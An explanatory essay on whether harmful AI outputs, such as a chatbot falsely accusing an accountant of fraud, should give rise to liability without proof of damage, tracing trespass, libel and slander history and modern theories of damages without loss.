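# Should some harmful AI outputs trigger liability without proof of damage?

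## What does it mean to sue without proof of damage?

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the person wronged can sue. Examples include carelessly hitting a pedestrian with a car, punching a stranger, walking onto a neighbour's land without permission and printing a damaging lie about a colleague. The person who sues is the claimant (Americans say "plaintiff"), and she usually wants money from the defendant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, she has to show only that her case is more probable than not, a lower standard than a prosecutor must meet. She needs no prior agreement with the defendant, because people owe these duties even to strangers. In the common-law countries (England and those whose law descends from England's, such as the United States, Canada and Australia), judges developed most tort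 law case by case. Most of continental Europe works from written codes.

Companies that make or sell AI systems can commit torts too, and lawyers are still working out which ones. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors whose summaries of the law US courts often follow, began a project on the question in October 2024. The project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, is about who should be responsible for harm that AI systems cause.

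Some AI outputs, though, wrong a person without causing a loss that she could prove in court. A chatbot may accuse her of a crime in an answer to someone who doesn't believe it. Software may produce a fake nude picture of her that doesn't cause her to lose her job or any money. An AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself) may get into her files without changing anything. She has no claim in any of these cases under most tort rules, but she might under a few old ones that cover wrongs that are "actionable per se", meaning that a person can sue without proving that the wrong caused any damage.

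These disputes usually involve a developer, which trains or releases the AI model, and a deployer, which uses it in a product or service. A tax-software firm that builds a help chatbot on another company's model is a deployer. One company can be both, as when an AI laboratory runs its own chatbot. The user is the person who types the question. The person wronged is often none of these and has never accepted the developer's or deployer's terms of service.

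### What a claimant normally proves

Negligence, the tort of careless injury, follows the usual pattern. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty, that he breached it, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. This report regroups these as a wrong, fault, causation and damage. Fault means intent, recklessness or carelessness.

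To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the connection was direct enough for the defendant to have reasonably anticipated the result. American courts readily compensate physical damage, such as a broken leg or a wrecked car, but they are much less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue.

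Suppose a driver looks at his phone and runs a red light. If he hits someone, he has committed a tort. If the crossing is empty, he has been just as careless and the police may fine him, but nobody can sue him for negligence. Banakas, in *Visions of Tort Law in Different Traditions*, describes actual harm as a condition of any negligence claim in English and American law.

### Two requirements that a rule can drop

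Fault and damage are separate requirements, and a legal rule can drop either one, or both.

| | Claimant must prove damage | Claimant need not prove damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimant must prove fault** | Negligence | Battery (the fault must be intent) |
| **Claimant need not prove fault** | Product liability | Libel at common law |

Product liability covers injuries from defective goods. The claimant must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect injured her. She doesn't have to show that anyone at the factory was careless. One reason courts have given is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the customer can.

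Battery is intentional contact with another person's body that is harmful or offensive or, in English law, simply unauthorised. An unwanted kiss is enough. If a punch breaks a tooth, the claimant can recover more to cover the dental bill, but she could sue even if the punch had not injured her. She seems to be excused from proving harm because the contact was intentional. Banakas notes that English law may require proof of damage when the contact was unintentional.

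Libel is defamation in writing or some other lasting form. Under the old common-law rule, the claimant had to show publication, meaning that the defendant had communicated the words to at least one person other than her. She also had to show that the words referred to her and would lower her in the eyes of ordinary people, but not that anybody actually thought less of her. The defendant was liable even if he believed the words and had checked them carefully, unless he could prove them true.

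The Congressional Research Service lists defamation among the intentional torts, which seems to contradict the table. That label did not fit the old rule, and it fits modern American law only loosely. The US Supreme Court began to require fault in libel cases in the 1960s, but carelessness can be enough when the claimant is a private individual.

### Damage and damages

Damage is harm, while damages are the money a court orders a defendant to pay. Damages are usually compensatory, so a defendant who negligently causes $3,000 of property damage may have to pay the owner $3,000. Compensation can also cover pain and suffering, and American courts occasionally add punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

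Special damage is a specific loss, usually financial, such as a cancelled contract, that the claimant must identify and prove. Presumed damages are compensation awarded without such proof, because the court assumes that this kind of wrong causes harm. A judge or jury sets the amount. In defamation cases, lawyers often call these "general damages", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an award for the fact of injury, in addition to any quantifiable losses.

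Nominal damages are a token sum, perhaps one dollar, awarded to recognize that a right was violated. Statutory damages are a sum or range that a legislature sets for each violation, say $1,000 for every unlawful recording, and the claimant collects it without proving what she lost. The difference matters most to a company whose system repeats the same wrong many times. A thousand claimants awarded a dollar each would cost it little besides lawyers' fees, but at a statutory $1,000 each they would cost it $1 million.

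A court can also grant an injunction, an order to stop doing something, though courts do this in only a limited range of tort cases. A person whose face is in a fake video that is still online may care more about the injunction than about the money.

Some legal systems reject token awards. French courts sometimes awarded "symbolic" damages until 2018, when the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court, condemned the practice. In Banakas's translation of the ruling, harm "must be compensated in full and not for the sake of principle".

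### Two misleading phrases

Strict liability means liability without proof of fault, and it usually still requires proof of damage. In arguments about AI, it is easily confused with automatic liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported on an October 2026 debate in which members of the European Parliament split over whether to revive an AI liability proposal that the European Commission had withdrawn the year before. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The manufacturer is liable in that case because the explosion caused damage. If a dangerous charger never explodes, its owner has no damage to claim for.

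"Negligence per se" is a shortcut for proving carelessness, and despite the similar name it is quite different from "actionable per se." CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a chapter of an American casebook, gives the standard rule that a person is negligent if, without excuse, he violates a statute designed to prevent the type of accident he causes, and the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. The LSU Law Center's *Negligence Per Se* gives the example of a driver who hits a child while driving at night without headlights. The child's lawyer can cite the headlight law instead of arguing about what a reasonable driver would have done, but the child must still prove an injury and that the missing headlights caused it. In some American courts, breaking the statute is only evidence of carelessness for the jury to weigh.

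Courts also enforce its limits strictly. One of the casebook's examples is Kevin McCarthy, a repairman who was badly hurt in 2010 when he fell from a ladder behind a seafood restaurant in New Hampshire. In 2011 a federal judge refused to let him rely on one of the ladder laws he cited, because it applied only to government employers. His ordinary negligence claim, about cooking grease on the pavement, went ahead.

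The same would hold for AI. If a developer breaks a safety statute and someone is injured as a result, negligence per se may mean she doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The doctrine doesn't help a person whom the breach did not hurt.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability directive, is a clear modern example of strict liability that still requires damage. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

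The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that puts its own name on someone else's product, which will include many deployers. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker can also be liable, so an injured person may be able to claim from both the company whose name is on a chatbot and the developer of its underlying model. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account any ability to keep learning after release. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

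No claimant has to prove fault. (The manufacturer does have some defences, among them proof that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.) But the right to compensation exists for only these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, or its destruction, except for the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
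- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Losses that follow from these, such as medical bills or lost income, count too. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination alone do not trigger liability, although claimants may have other laws to rely on. Even for lost data, owners may get no compensation if they can restore the files from a backup at no cost. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade article, concludes that firms selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people even if they are not at fault, but not for lost money.

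Under the directive, courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, but the claimant must always prove damage. The drafters included these presumptions because they knew that an ordinary person can hardly prove what went wrong inside an AI system. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if the product malfunctioned obviously in normal use. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of the defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption on that point too.

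### One false sentence under four rules

In an invented case, a tax-software firm runs a help chatbot on a developer's model. A user asks it about accountants in his town, and the answer names one of them and falsely states that she committed fraud. The user has employed her for ten years and does not believe it, but he mentions it to her when they next meet. Nobody else has seen the answer. She has lost no clients, and she is angry but not ill. She sues the developer.

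Her negligence claim fails because she has suffered no injury. That is so even if she can prove carelessness, for instance that the developer knew its model invented accusations about real people and released it without any check. If the user had believed the answer and taken a $6,000 job elsewhere, she would have a loss, but a purely financial one, which courts hesitate to compensate in negligence.

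Her claim would also fail under the EU's product liability directive, even if the user had believed the answer, because the directive does not cover a damaged reputation or a lost fee. It would cover an illness that a doctor could certify. Even then, the developer could argue that a false sentence is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. It is unclear how courts will draw the line between a chatbot's software and its words.

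Battery cannot apply, since nobody touched her. Under a similar rule that required intent but not damage, she would fail again, because nobody at the developer meant to accuse her of anything. If a rival accountant had deliberately set up a chatbot to spread the story, such a rule would let her sue him without proof of loss.

Under the old law of libel, she would win if the court treated the developer as the publisher of the chatbot's answer. One reader other than herself would be enough for publication. The reader's disbelief would be no defence, because courts asked what the words would mean to an ordinary reader, not whether the actual reader believed them. The developer's lack of intent would be no defence either. She could recover presumed damages, though the sum might well be small with only one sceptical reader, and she could ask for an injunction against repetition. English and American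 law have since added requirements that would probably defeat her claim, and people who sue over real chatbot statements in those countries have to meet them.

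## How did courts come to allow claims without proof of damage?

In medieval England, a person who wanted to sue in the king's courts first had to buy a writ, a royal order that summoned the defendant. Each kind of complaint had its own form of writ, and anyone whose complaint fitted none of them had to try a local court. Two of these forms, trespass and the action on the case, account for much of the modern divide between claims that need proof of damage and claims that don't.

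### Trespass and the action on the case

A claimant used trespass to sue over a direct attack on his body, land or goods. The Ames Foundation, which publishes early English legal records, prints a specimen writ in which the claimant complains of acts done to his "grave damage" and "against our peace", meaning the king's peace. It also prints a case from 1290 in which Walter de Brainton sued Herbert of Pinn and Herbert's son John for burning down his houses with his goods inside.

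In 1278 the Statute of Gloucester confined trespass claims in the royal courts to beatings, wounds, maimings and lost property worth at least 40 shillings, which was most of a year's pay for a labourer. Soon afterwards claimants began to use a standard form that always alleged the defendant had acted "with force and arms". In 1317, for example, a man named Rattlesdene complained that the defendants had drawn off part of his wine and refilled the barrel with salt water, and his writ alleged that they did this with swords and bows and arrows. By the 1350s royal judges would usually refuse a trespass writ without the words "with force and arms", so claimants included them whether or not they were true.

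A claimant now got into court by alleging violence against the king's peace, and the size of his loss mattered much less. The statute, which set a minimum loss, may have helped to create a claim that required no loss, but it is hard to tell how much of the change it caused.

The formula alleging violence made little sense when the defendant was incompetent. In 1348 the King's Bench heard a claim against a Humber ferryman who had lost a customer's horse in the crossing, although the claim did not mention weapons. In 1369 another royal court, the Common Pleas, accepted that a man suing over careless treatment of his horse did not need to allege force. By the 1390s such claims were common. Lawyers called them actions on the case, because the claimant set out the facts of his own case instead of a stock phrase. Since he could not allege a breach of the peace, he sued over his loss, and without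 a loss he had no claim.

Eighteenth-century lawyers explained the difference between the writs of trespass and case with the example of a log thrown into the road. A passer-by struck by the log could sue in trespass without proving damage, but one who tripped over it later had to sue in case and prove that she was hurt. Parliament abolished the separate writs in the nineteenth century, but judges kept the different rules on damage. Battery, which descends from trespass, needs no proof of damage, while negligence, which descends from case, does. A driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing therefore owes nobody compensation.

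### Ashby's vote and Entick's papers

The best-known statement of the principle behind trespass comes from a different kind of action, an action on the case. Ashby, a townsman of Aylesbury entitled to vote for members of Parliament, sued White, an officer who had turned him away at the poll. Ashby had lost no money. In 1703 three of the four judges rejected his claim, and one of them, Powell, objected that there was no "hurt or damage" to him.

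Chief Justice Holt dissented in *Ashby v White*, answering that "every injury imports a damage", even one that costs the victim nothing. By "injury" he meant the violation of a right. He drew all his comparisons from claims that courts already allowed. A man could sue over slander that lost him no money, a cuff on the ear that needed no plaster, or someone riding across his land. According to the extract in *Records of Judicial Cases (1691-1710)*, an anthology of constitutional cases, Holt thought it didn't matter whether Ashby's candidate had won. When his colleagues worried that every rejected voter would sue, he replied that if people committed more wrongs, there had to be more claims.

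In *Barnardiston v Soame*, an election dispute that lasted from 1674 to 1689, lawyers had already fought over whether courts give a remedy on mere proof of a wrong. The claimant lost. Sharwood, in an article on that case, calls this the central question of civil liability. Ashby eventually got a remedy in 1704, when the House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed the decision against him and adopted Holt's result.

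Judges in England and America later repeated Holt's maxim. In 1838 the American judge Joseph Story, in a dispute over water for a mill, wrote that a claimant who proved a wrong but no loss should get at least nominal damages. But the maxim helps a claimant only after the court has decided what her right covers. In *Embrey v Owen* (1851), mill owners lost their case even though the English court accepted that a person could sue over an invaded right without visible damage. Their neighbour had taken water from the stream to irrigate his fields, and the judges held that a landowner on the bank was entitled to make reasonable use of it. The dispute was therefore about the limits of the mill owners' right, and the absence of harm counted heavily against them on that question.

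The boundaries are much clearer for land. On 11 November 1762, Nathan Carrington and three other royal messengers walked through the open front door of John Entick's house in Stepney, east of London. They had a warrant from the Earl of Halifax, a Secretary of State, to seize Entick and his papers, because an informer had linked him to *The Monitor*, a weekly paper that attacked the government. They stayed for four hours, searched his desk and drawers, read whatever they liked and took some papers away.

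In *Entick v Carrington & Ors* (1765), Entick sued in trespass, using the medieval formula to allege that the men had come with force and arms and broken his locks. The jury rejected both allegations and found only that they had entered, disturbed him, searched the house, read his papers and carried some off. It set damages at £300 if the judges held the warrant unlawful, which they did. The court said English law held property so sacred that anyone who set foot on a neighbour's land without permission was a trespasser, "though he does no damage at all".

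According to a longer version of the judgment in *Records of Judicial Cases (1763-1820)*, an intruder who admitted entering lost unless he could point to a law that allowed it. As proof that claimants did not need to show damage, the chief justice, Lord Camden, cited their practice of accusing trespassers of bruising the grass. He said that merely looking at something was not a trespass, but that taking away private papers made a trespass worse and justified higher damages because their contents were secret.

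The court did not need the remark about doing no damage to decide Entick's case, since he had lost papers and been disturbed for four hours. Camden treated the rule as already settled. The judgment also shows that such a rule does little for people who cannot go to court. Messengers had carried out similar warrants for about eighty years without being sued, which the judges put down to the "guilt or poverty" of the people searched.

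### Slander, and a cook who might have lived

Trespass did not cover lies, because a lie doesn't touch anyone's body or land. According to *Actions on the case for defamation*, a chapter on the early cases, the orthodox view before about 1500 was that only the church courts could deal with defamatory words. Martin (1966) writes in *Defamation Defined* that the speaker usually had to admit the falsehood before the clergy and apologise. The church courts could not award damages, so a man who lost customers because of a lie was not compensated. In the sixteenth century the royal judges began to let him sue for the loss through an action on the case.

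The judges soon had far more of these suits than they wanted. They then adopted a rule that if words could have two meanings, the court would assume the milder one. Martin finds no clear reason for the rule but cites an earlier historian's suggestion that the judges were trying to reduce their caseload.

In *Holt v Astrigg* (1607), Sir Thomas Holt sued over a story that he had struck his cook on the head with a cleaver, so that one half lay on one shoulder and the other half on the other. The judges ruled against Holt because nobody had said that the cook died, so Holt had not been accused of murder.

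In *Keymer v. Clark*, decided around 1626 and later reprinted in a North Carolina volume, the defendant had said that Keymer had four or five children by his housemaid and had killed them or had them killed. The judges reasoned that the maid might have been Keymer's wife, and that he might have killed the children lawfully, as an officer of justice. The same report mentions a man accused of stealing a "piece", which the judges worried could mean either a gun or a gold coin.

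These rulings are good evidence that judges thought people sued too readily over words. They do not show how many of the suits were spiteful, because reporters chose cases for their points of law, and the rule defeated serious claims as easily as petty ones. One serious claim concerned a rumour that a man had murdered his own children. Parliament tried a more careful remedy in 1623. If a jury valued a slander at less than 40 shillings, the claimant could not recover more in legal costs than he had won in damages. He could still sue over a trivial insult, but he would probably lose money.

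Most slanders remained actions on the case, so the claimant had to prove special damage. By about 1600 the judges had exempted three kinds of accusation, and Parliament added another in 1891:

- Crime. A person accused of theft or murder might face trial and the gallows. Some judges took this reason very literally. In *Eckart v. Wilson*, an 1823 case from Pennsylvania, the defendant had accused the claimant of poisoning one Bob Waters, who turned out to be alive. The trial judge told the jury that the claim failed, since nobody could be executed for murdering a living man. The appeal judge complained of being "seriously called on" to decide such a point so late in the day.
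- Contagious disease. Other people would shun the sufferer. Wilmot, the chief justice in *Villers v Monsley* (1769), put it bluntly in a case about written ridicule. According to The Law Project's *Case Summary*, he said that nobody would eat or drink with a man who had the itch and smelled of brimstone. The itch was probably scabies, which people treated with sulphur.
- Unfitness for an office, trade or profession. The reason here was livelihood. An early law report that Linguistic DNA, a research project on early English books, reproduces compares a man's calling to his freehold, meaning land that he owns outright. To call a doctor a killer of patients was, on this view, rather like invading his field.
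- Unchastity in a woman. The royal judges had left sexual insults to the church courts, where many of the people who sued were women. When Parliament ended the church courts' power over defamation in 1855, a woman falsely accused of adultery had no remedy unless she could prove a specific loss, such as a broken engagement. In 1861 Lord Campbell called this state of the law unsatisfactory, and Lord Brougham thought "barbarous" a better word. The Slander of Women Act 1891 removed the need to prove loss. It also limited costs, as the 1623 statute had, unless the judge certified that the woman had reasonable grounds to sue.

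The UK Supreme Court's *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd and another* (2019) gives one reason for all four: such words are especially likely to injure a reputation. That doesn't explain why other words were left out. Calling a man a liar and a coward in a crowded market could ruin his standing in the town, yet he had no claim unless he could show what money he had lost.

### Libel and the Star Chamber

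Written defamation reached the common-law courts by another route. According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1860, the church courts grew weak after the Reformation, and the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, took over their work on such offences. Martin adds that the printing press alarmed the Crown. The Star Chamber borrowed a Roman rule against public defamation and punished writing more harshly than speech, reasoning that a written lie was harder to correct.

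The court was punishing a crime and had little interest in compensation. In 1605, in a case about a libel against John Whitgift, an archbishop of Canterbury who had recently died, it held that truth was no defence and that a person could commit the offence against the dead. It reasoned that even a true libel could provoke the victim's family to revenge and so disturb the peace, whether or not it had harmed the victim.

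Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and the common-law judges took over libel cases. By about 1670 they were letting people sue for damages over written words that would have given them no claim if spoken. Nobody seems to have argued the point thoroughly until 1812, when *Thorley v Lord Kerry* came before a court of appeal. Thorley had sent Lord Kerry an unsealed letter accusing him of hiding malice and falsehood under a cloak of religion, and a servant had read it. The accusation was general abuse that fit none of the slander categories, and Kerry had not proved special damage.

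Sir James Mansfield, who gave the judgment, found all the usual reasons for the special rule unconvincing. Some lawyers argued that writing showed more malice than speech. Mansfield answered that a claimant sues for the damage she has suffered, which the writer's malice doesn't increase. Others argued that writing spread further, but he replied that a remark about a merchant on the floor of the Royal Exchange could reach many more people than a private letter. He thought the danger to the peace justified criminal prosecution but not paying the victim, and that prosecution already protected people's reputations well enough.

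Mansfield could find only one argument for the rule that every libel was actionable without proof of loss, which was that the rule was old. Judges as eminent as Matthew Hale and Lord Hardwicke had accepted it, and courts had acted on it for at least a century. Mansfield thought it too late to change, though he said he would have decided the other way if the question had been new. Kerry kept his damages, and the rule was settled from then on.

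In an 1860 opinion reproduced by Counsel Stack, a Wisconsin court defended the rule. It reasoned that people say harsh things in sudden anger, and the law makes allowance for that weakness, but a person who writes or prints has had time to think, and the result is permanent. Mansfield had addressed malice and audience size but not really permanence. Permanence seems the strongest of the arguments, because a letter can turn up again years later in front of people who don't know anyone ever denied it.

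Several politicians tried to remove the distinction between libel and slander. Henry Brougham wanted claimants to be able to sue for slander without proving loss, as they already could for libel. Daniel O'Connell, the Irish leader and a former journalist, wanted to apply the slander categories to libel so that newspapers could predict what would get them sued. A House of Lords committee sided with Brougham in 1843. Parliament did not act on its advice, but New South Wales did in 1847.

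### The two Artemus Joneses

Fault disappeared from defamation more gradually. Claimants had always alleged that the defendant spoke or wrote "maliciously". In *Bromage v Prosser* (1825), Prosser had, apparently in good faith, repeated a rumour that a bank had stopped paying out, and the jury found for him because he had meant no harm. The judges ordered a new trial, holding that in most cases "malice" meant only that the defendant had published the words on purpose and without a legal excuse, such as a former employer's right to give an honest reference.

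By the 1880s cheap popular newspapers were printing more gossip for many more readers, and editors began to complain about libel juries. T. P. O'Connor, who edited one of the new papers, wrote in 1889 of "savage hatred to journalism" in the jury box and of scandalous awards. He had a stake in the matter, but the novelist Anthony Trollope had noticed the danger too, remarking in *The Way We Live Now* (1875) that no editor was ever taken to court for praising someone too highly. Attacking a man could cost hundreds of pounds, sometimes thousands. A publisher sued by someone with no provable loss would pay much of that to defend himself, even if he won. Nobody has a reliable count of the weak claims that newspapers paid off or the true stories they dropped.

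The case that settled the question of intent arose from a humorous article in the *Sunday Chronicle*. The paper's Paris correspondent described an Englishman called Artemus Jones enjoying himself at the French seaside with a woman who was not his wife. According to Casebriefs, a site that summarises cases for law students, the article described Jones as a churchwarden from Peckham, in south London. Both sides accepted that the newspaper had intended the character to be fictional.

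Thomas Artemus Jones was a barrister from North Wales who had once written for the same newspaper under the name Artemus Jones. He was not a churchwarden and had no connection with Peckham. He sued, and people who knew him told the jury they had thought the article was about him. The jury awarded him £1,750, more than £200,000 in today's money. The Court of Appeal upheld the award with one judge dissenting, and the newspaper's owners appealed again.

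The House of Lords unanimously ruled against the publishers in *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (decided in 1909 but usually cited as 1910). Lord Loreburn, the Lord Chancellor, held that libel consists in using language that people who know the circumstances would reasonably take as defamatory of the claimant. Neither the writer's private intention nor an honest and reasonable belief that the words were true was a defence. He approved the trial judge's instruction to the jury that the claim had to fail if a sensible reader would have taken Artemus Jones for an imaginary type, like Dickens's Mr Pecksniff. Otherwise the only question was whether people who knew the real Jones would think the article meant him.

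Lord Shaw denied that the rule was new and quoted a judge who had told an earlier jury much the same thing. Later historians have tended to see the decision as the one that made liability for libel strict. Both views are partly right. Courts had long ignored a defendant's claim that he meant no harm, but this decision held the owners of the *Sunday Chronicle* liable to a man they had not had in mind.

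The rule was less harsh on these facts, because Jones had worked for the newspaper and his name was well known in the district where it sold. An editor who checked would probably have found him. Loreburn relied on this when he defended the size of the award, which he called "certainly heavy". He said the jury was entitled to suspect "some ingredient of recklessness" and to decide that this kind of article deserved condemnation. Jones did not have to prove fault to win, but fault helped to justify the amount he received. The jury could punish the newspaper through presumed damages, without proof of what harm the article had done him.

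## What justifies a remedy when no loss is shown?

Sir James Mansfield kept the special rule for libel in 1812 only because it was old. There are two better arguments for letting people sue without proof of loss. One is that some wrongs usually do harm that nobody can trace, so courts should assume that harm occurred. The other is that violating a right is itself the wrong, whatever follows from it. Proof that no harm occurred would defeat a claim based on the first argument but not one based on the second.

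### Harm that nobody can trace

Suppose a local newspaper falsely reports that a dentist drinks before work. Some people who would have booked with her go elsewhere, and none of them tells her why. She notices only that she has fewer bookings that spring, which a new competitor could also explain. If the court requires her to name the patients she lost, her claim will fail, even though almost everyone in the courtroom thinks the story hurt her.

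Whether the court should presume harm or require proof depends on how many victims of such a wrong are harmed, and how many of those can prove it. If 80 of 100 people in the dentist's position lose business but only 10 can prove it, a court that requires proof wrongly turns away 70 people, while one that presumes harm pays 20 who lost nothing. If only 10 of the 100 lose business and 8 can prove it, requiring proof wrongly turns away 2 people, while presuming harm pays 90 who lost nothing.

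If *h* is the share of victims who suffer harm and *t* is the share of those harmed who can prove it, presuming harm leads to fewer mistakes than requiring proof when *h* is greater than 1/(2 − *t*). If hardly anyone can prove harm, slightly more than half of victims must suffer it for this to hold. The threshold rises to two-thirds if half of those harmed can prove it, and to about 91 per cent if nine in ten can. Judges have no such figures for libel or trespass, so they go by experience.

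This arithmetic gives both mistakes equal weight, but one may be worse than the other. A presumption of harm applies only after the claimant has proved the wrong, so any mistaken payment comes from a wrongdoer. That is less reassuring where the rule does not require fault, because the wrongdoer may have been as careful as possible.

A court that presumes harm must also choose a sum without evidence. *Vindicatory Damages* (2015), a lecture by the Australian judge James Edelman, describes a company that lost the use of a commercial vehicle for 11 weeks and gave no evidence of the cost. The trial judge awarded £2, and the Court of Appeal raised it to £450. Businesses seldom keep vehicles they have no use for, so £450 was probably closer to the actual loss.

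That reasoning does not explain *The Mediana* (1900), another of Edelman's examples. The Mersey Docks and Harbour Board lost the use of a damaged lightship, a moored vessel that guides other ships. The Board was a public authority that made no profit, and it kept a spare lightship for such emergencies. It still recovered substantial damages. The evidence showed why the Board had no financial loss, so nobody could say that a loss existed but was hard to trace.

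If a court only presumes harm, the defendant should be free to disprove it. In *Lewis v Australian Capital Territory* (2020), an unlawful detention case in the High Court of Australia, two judges discussed a defamation claimant whose reputation is already so bad that the lie could not damage it further. The claimant still wins, but gets only nominal damages. The argument about untraceable harm explains why the damages are nominal, but not why the claimant wins.

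Rebuttal can also hurt claimants. A newspaper that wants to show that the dentist had no good name to lose will call witnesses, and the trial becomes an inquiry into her life. A sensible rule would consider who holds the evidence. A website operator may have records showing that nobody opened a page, which the person named on it cannot check, but she does have her own accounts. There is a good case for presuming that people read and believed the page, and for asking her to prove any lost income she wants compensation for.

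A court that presumes harm and refuses to let the defendant rebut the presumption is requiring payment for the wrong itself rather than estimating harm. To justify that, it needs an argument about rights or about deterring risky conduct.

### The violation as the wrong

Chief Justice Holt relied on the argument about rights in *Ashby v White*, when he compared a lost vote to a cuff on the ear. Robert Stevens, an English scholar of private law, is one of its leading modern defenders. In *Torts and Rights* (2007), he described some awards as "substitutive" damages, money that takes the place of the right the defendant infringed. According to Fell and Field's *The Actual Loss Illusion* (2024), he now calls this compensation for the wrong, as distinct from compensation for any loss the wrong caused.

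Varuhas (2013), in *The Concept of "Vindication" in the Law of Torts*, argues that torts actionable per se (without proof of damage) mainly serve to vindicate the interests they protect, by which he means affirming the importance of those interests. For these torts, he treats the interference itself as the damage. The court sets the award objectively, whether or not the claimant suffered financial, physical or emotional effects. He does not extend this to negligence, where claimants recover only for the factual effects of the wrong.

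Stevens goes further and regards the infringement of rights as the basis of all tort law. Murphy (2019), in *The Heterogeneity of Tort Law*, objects that several important torts do not infringe any private right. If he is correct, rights cannot explain all of tort law, but they may still explain battery and trespass.

In *What Is a Tort?*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that torts mostly identify when one person is morally responsible for causing unjust damage to another, and denies that they exist to recognise and redress wrongs. He warns against inferring the law's moral purpose from names such as battery and defamation, which sound like kinds of mistreatment. Anyone who defends awards without loss therefore needs to explain why a violation calls for payment, and cannot just point to the traditional list of torts.

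### Pictures of a person in a coma

In *Damages Without Loss*, Steel (2023) tries to explain what justifies a remedy when no loss is shown. He defines a loss as being worse off than one would have been without the wrong. In one of his examples, a computer malfunction causes someone to post naked pictures of another person on the internet without consent. The person in the pictures is in a coma, and so feels no shame. Steel expects that an English court would still award a substantial sum.

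English judges would say that they were compensating the subject for losing control over private information. Steel thinks this is inaccurate, because such pictures remain private in law even after strangers have seen them. The subject can still forbid anyone to use them and has lost no legal right. A critic could reply that the subject cares about practical control and has lost it.

Steel has a better argument, about harm that would have happened anyway. A worker who would have lost his wages in any case gets no compensation for them. But if someone would have agreed to the publication of her private information, English courts seem to reduce her award for an unauthorised disclosure rather than cancel it. Steel reasons that if the award were simply for loss, she should get nothing.

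He also rejects the idea that victims in such cases have lost a chance to decide. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, the hospital fails to record the refusal, and the surgeon operates and improves the patient's leg. The patient had the chance to decide, but the surgeon still wronged him.

Steel concludes that some rights protect people's interest in choosing what happens to their bodies, property and private information, and in having others respect those choices. Damages compensate for interference with that interest, and the sum can reflect how much the choice mattered. For example, using someone's land for a year interferes more than using it for ten minutes.

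It is harder to say why the response should be money, and Steel admits that the deeper justification remains "somewhat unclear". One of his reasons is that a wrongdoer should go on serving the purpose of the duty he broke. A builder who delivers a leaking swimming pool should pay for the repair, even if the leak happened to leave the owner better off. But money can't undo the fact that people have seen the pictures.

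Another reason is fairness to people injured by several wrongdoers. If two careless shooters hit the same arm in the same place, neither should escape liability by pointing out that the other's bullet would have broken the arm anyway. This reason doesn't apply to the coma example, which involves one computer and one wrongdoer.

Steel's remaining reason is that a substantial award can show how seriously the legal system takes the victim, whereas a token award might trivialise the wrong. He thinks this applies mainly to culpable wrongs, because an innocent accident is less likely to damage the victim's self-respect. He suggests it may also apply when an innocent wrongdoer then culpably fails to acknowledge what happened.

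That suggestion fits the coma example well. As soon as the malfunction happens, the subject has a strong claim to an injunction ordering the removal of the pictures, and to a declaration, a formal statement by the court, that nobody had permission to post them. Neither remedy requires the court to put a price on anything. The subject's claim to a large sum becomes much stronger if the owner of the computer learns about the pictures and leaves them up.

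### The case for paying only for loss

Descheemaeker (2015), in *The harms of privacy*, argues that courts must choose between two models. In one, the wrong is separate from the losses that follow, such as lost money or distress, and the court compensates only for those losses. In the other, the wrong is itself the loss, and the court compensates for the violation. He thinks courts should not combine them, because a court that has compensated for the violation has no reason to compensate again for the harm that flows directly from it.

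In *Gulati v MGN* (2015), a case against the publisher of the *Daily Mirror*, the English Court of Appeal held that claimants could be compensated for losing control of their private information as well as for any distress.

Steel replies that the two kinds of award can coexist, because different rights have different purposes. If a right exists only to protect people from loss, as he thinks is true of the torts that protect business interests, a claimant without a loss should get nothing. He also accepts that some violations are too trivial for an award, and cites a 2019 Court of Appeal decision that would have excluded an accidental data breach that the company quickly put right. (The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021, holding that the data protection statute then in force required proof of damage or distress.)

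This largely answers the worry that awards without loss would replace ordinary damages. It is less convincing on double payment. If a court has paid someone because strangers could see her pictures, a separate award for her distress at that fact is hard to justify. The court could instead treat her distress as a sign of how serious the violation was, and make one award.

Andrew Burrows, whose textbook on remedies is a standard English work, argues that a careful enough account of loss can explain and justify most of these awards without a separate category. For instance, a landowner whose neighbour parks on her drive for a month has lost the fee she could have charged him. Where Burrows finds no real loss, as in *The Mediana*, he thinks the court was wrong to make the award.

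English courts make a trespasser who parks on someone's land pay a parking fee, even if the landowner would have refused permission at any price. The fee is a convincing loss only if she would have accepted it. The courts also reject the argument that another trespasser would have parked there instead. Burrows could call these awards mistakes, but there are many of them.

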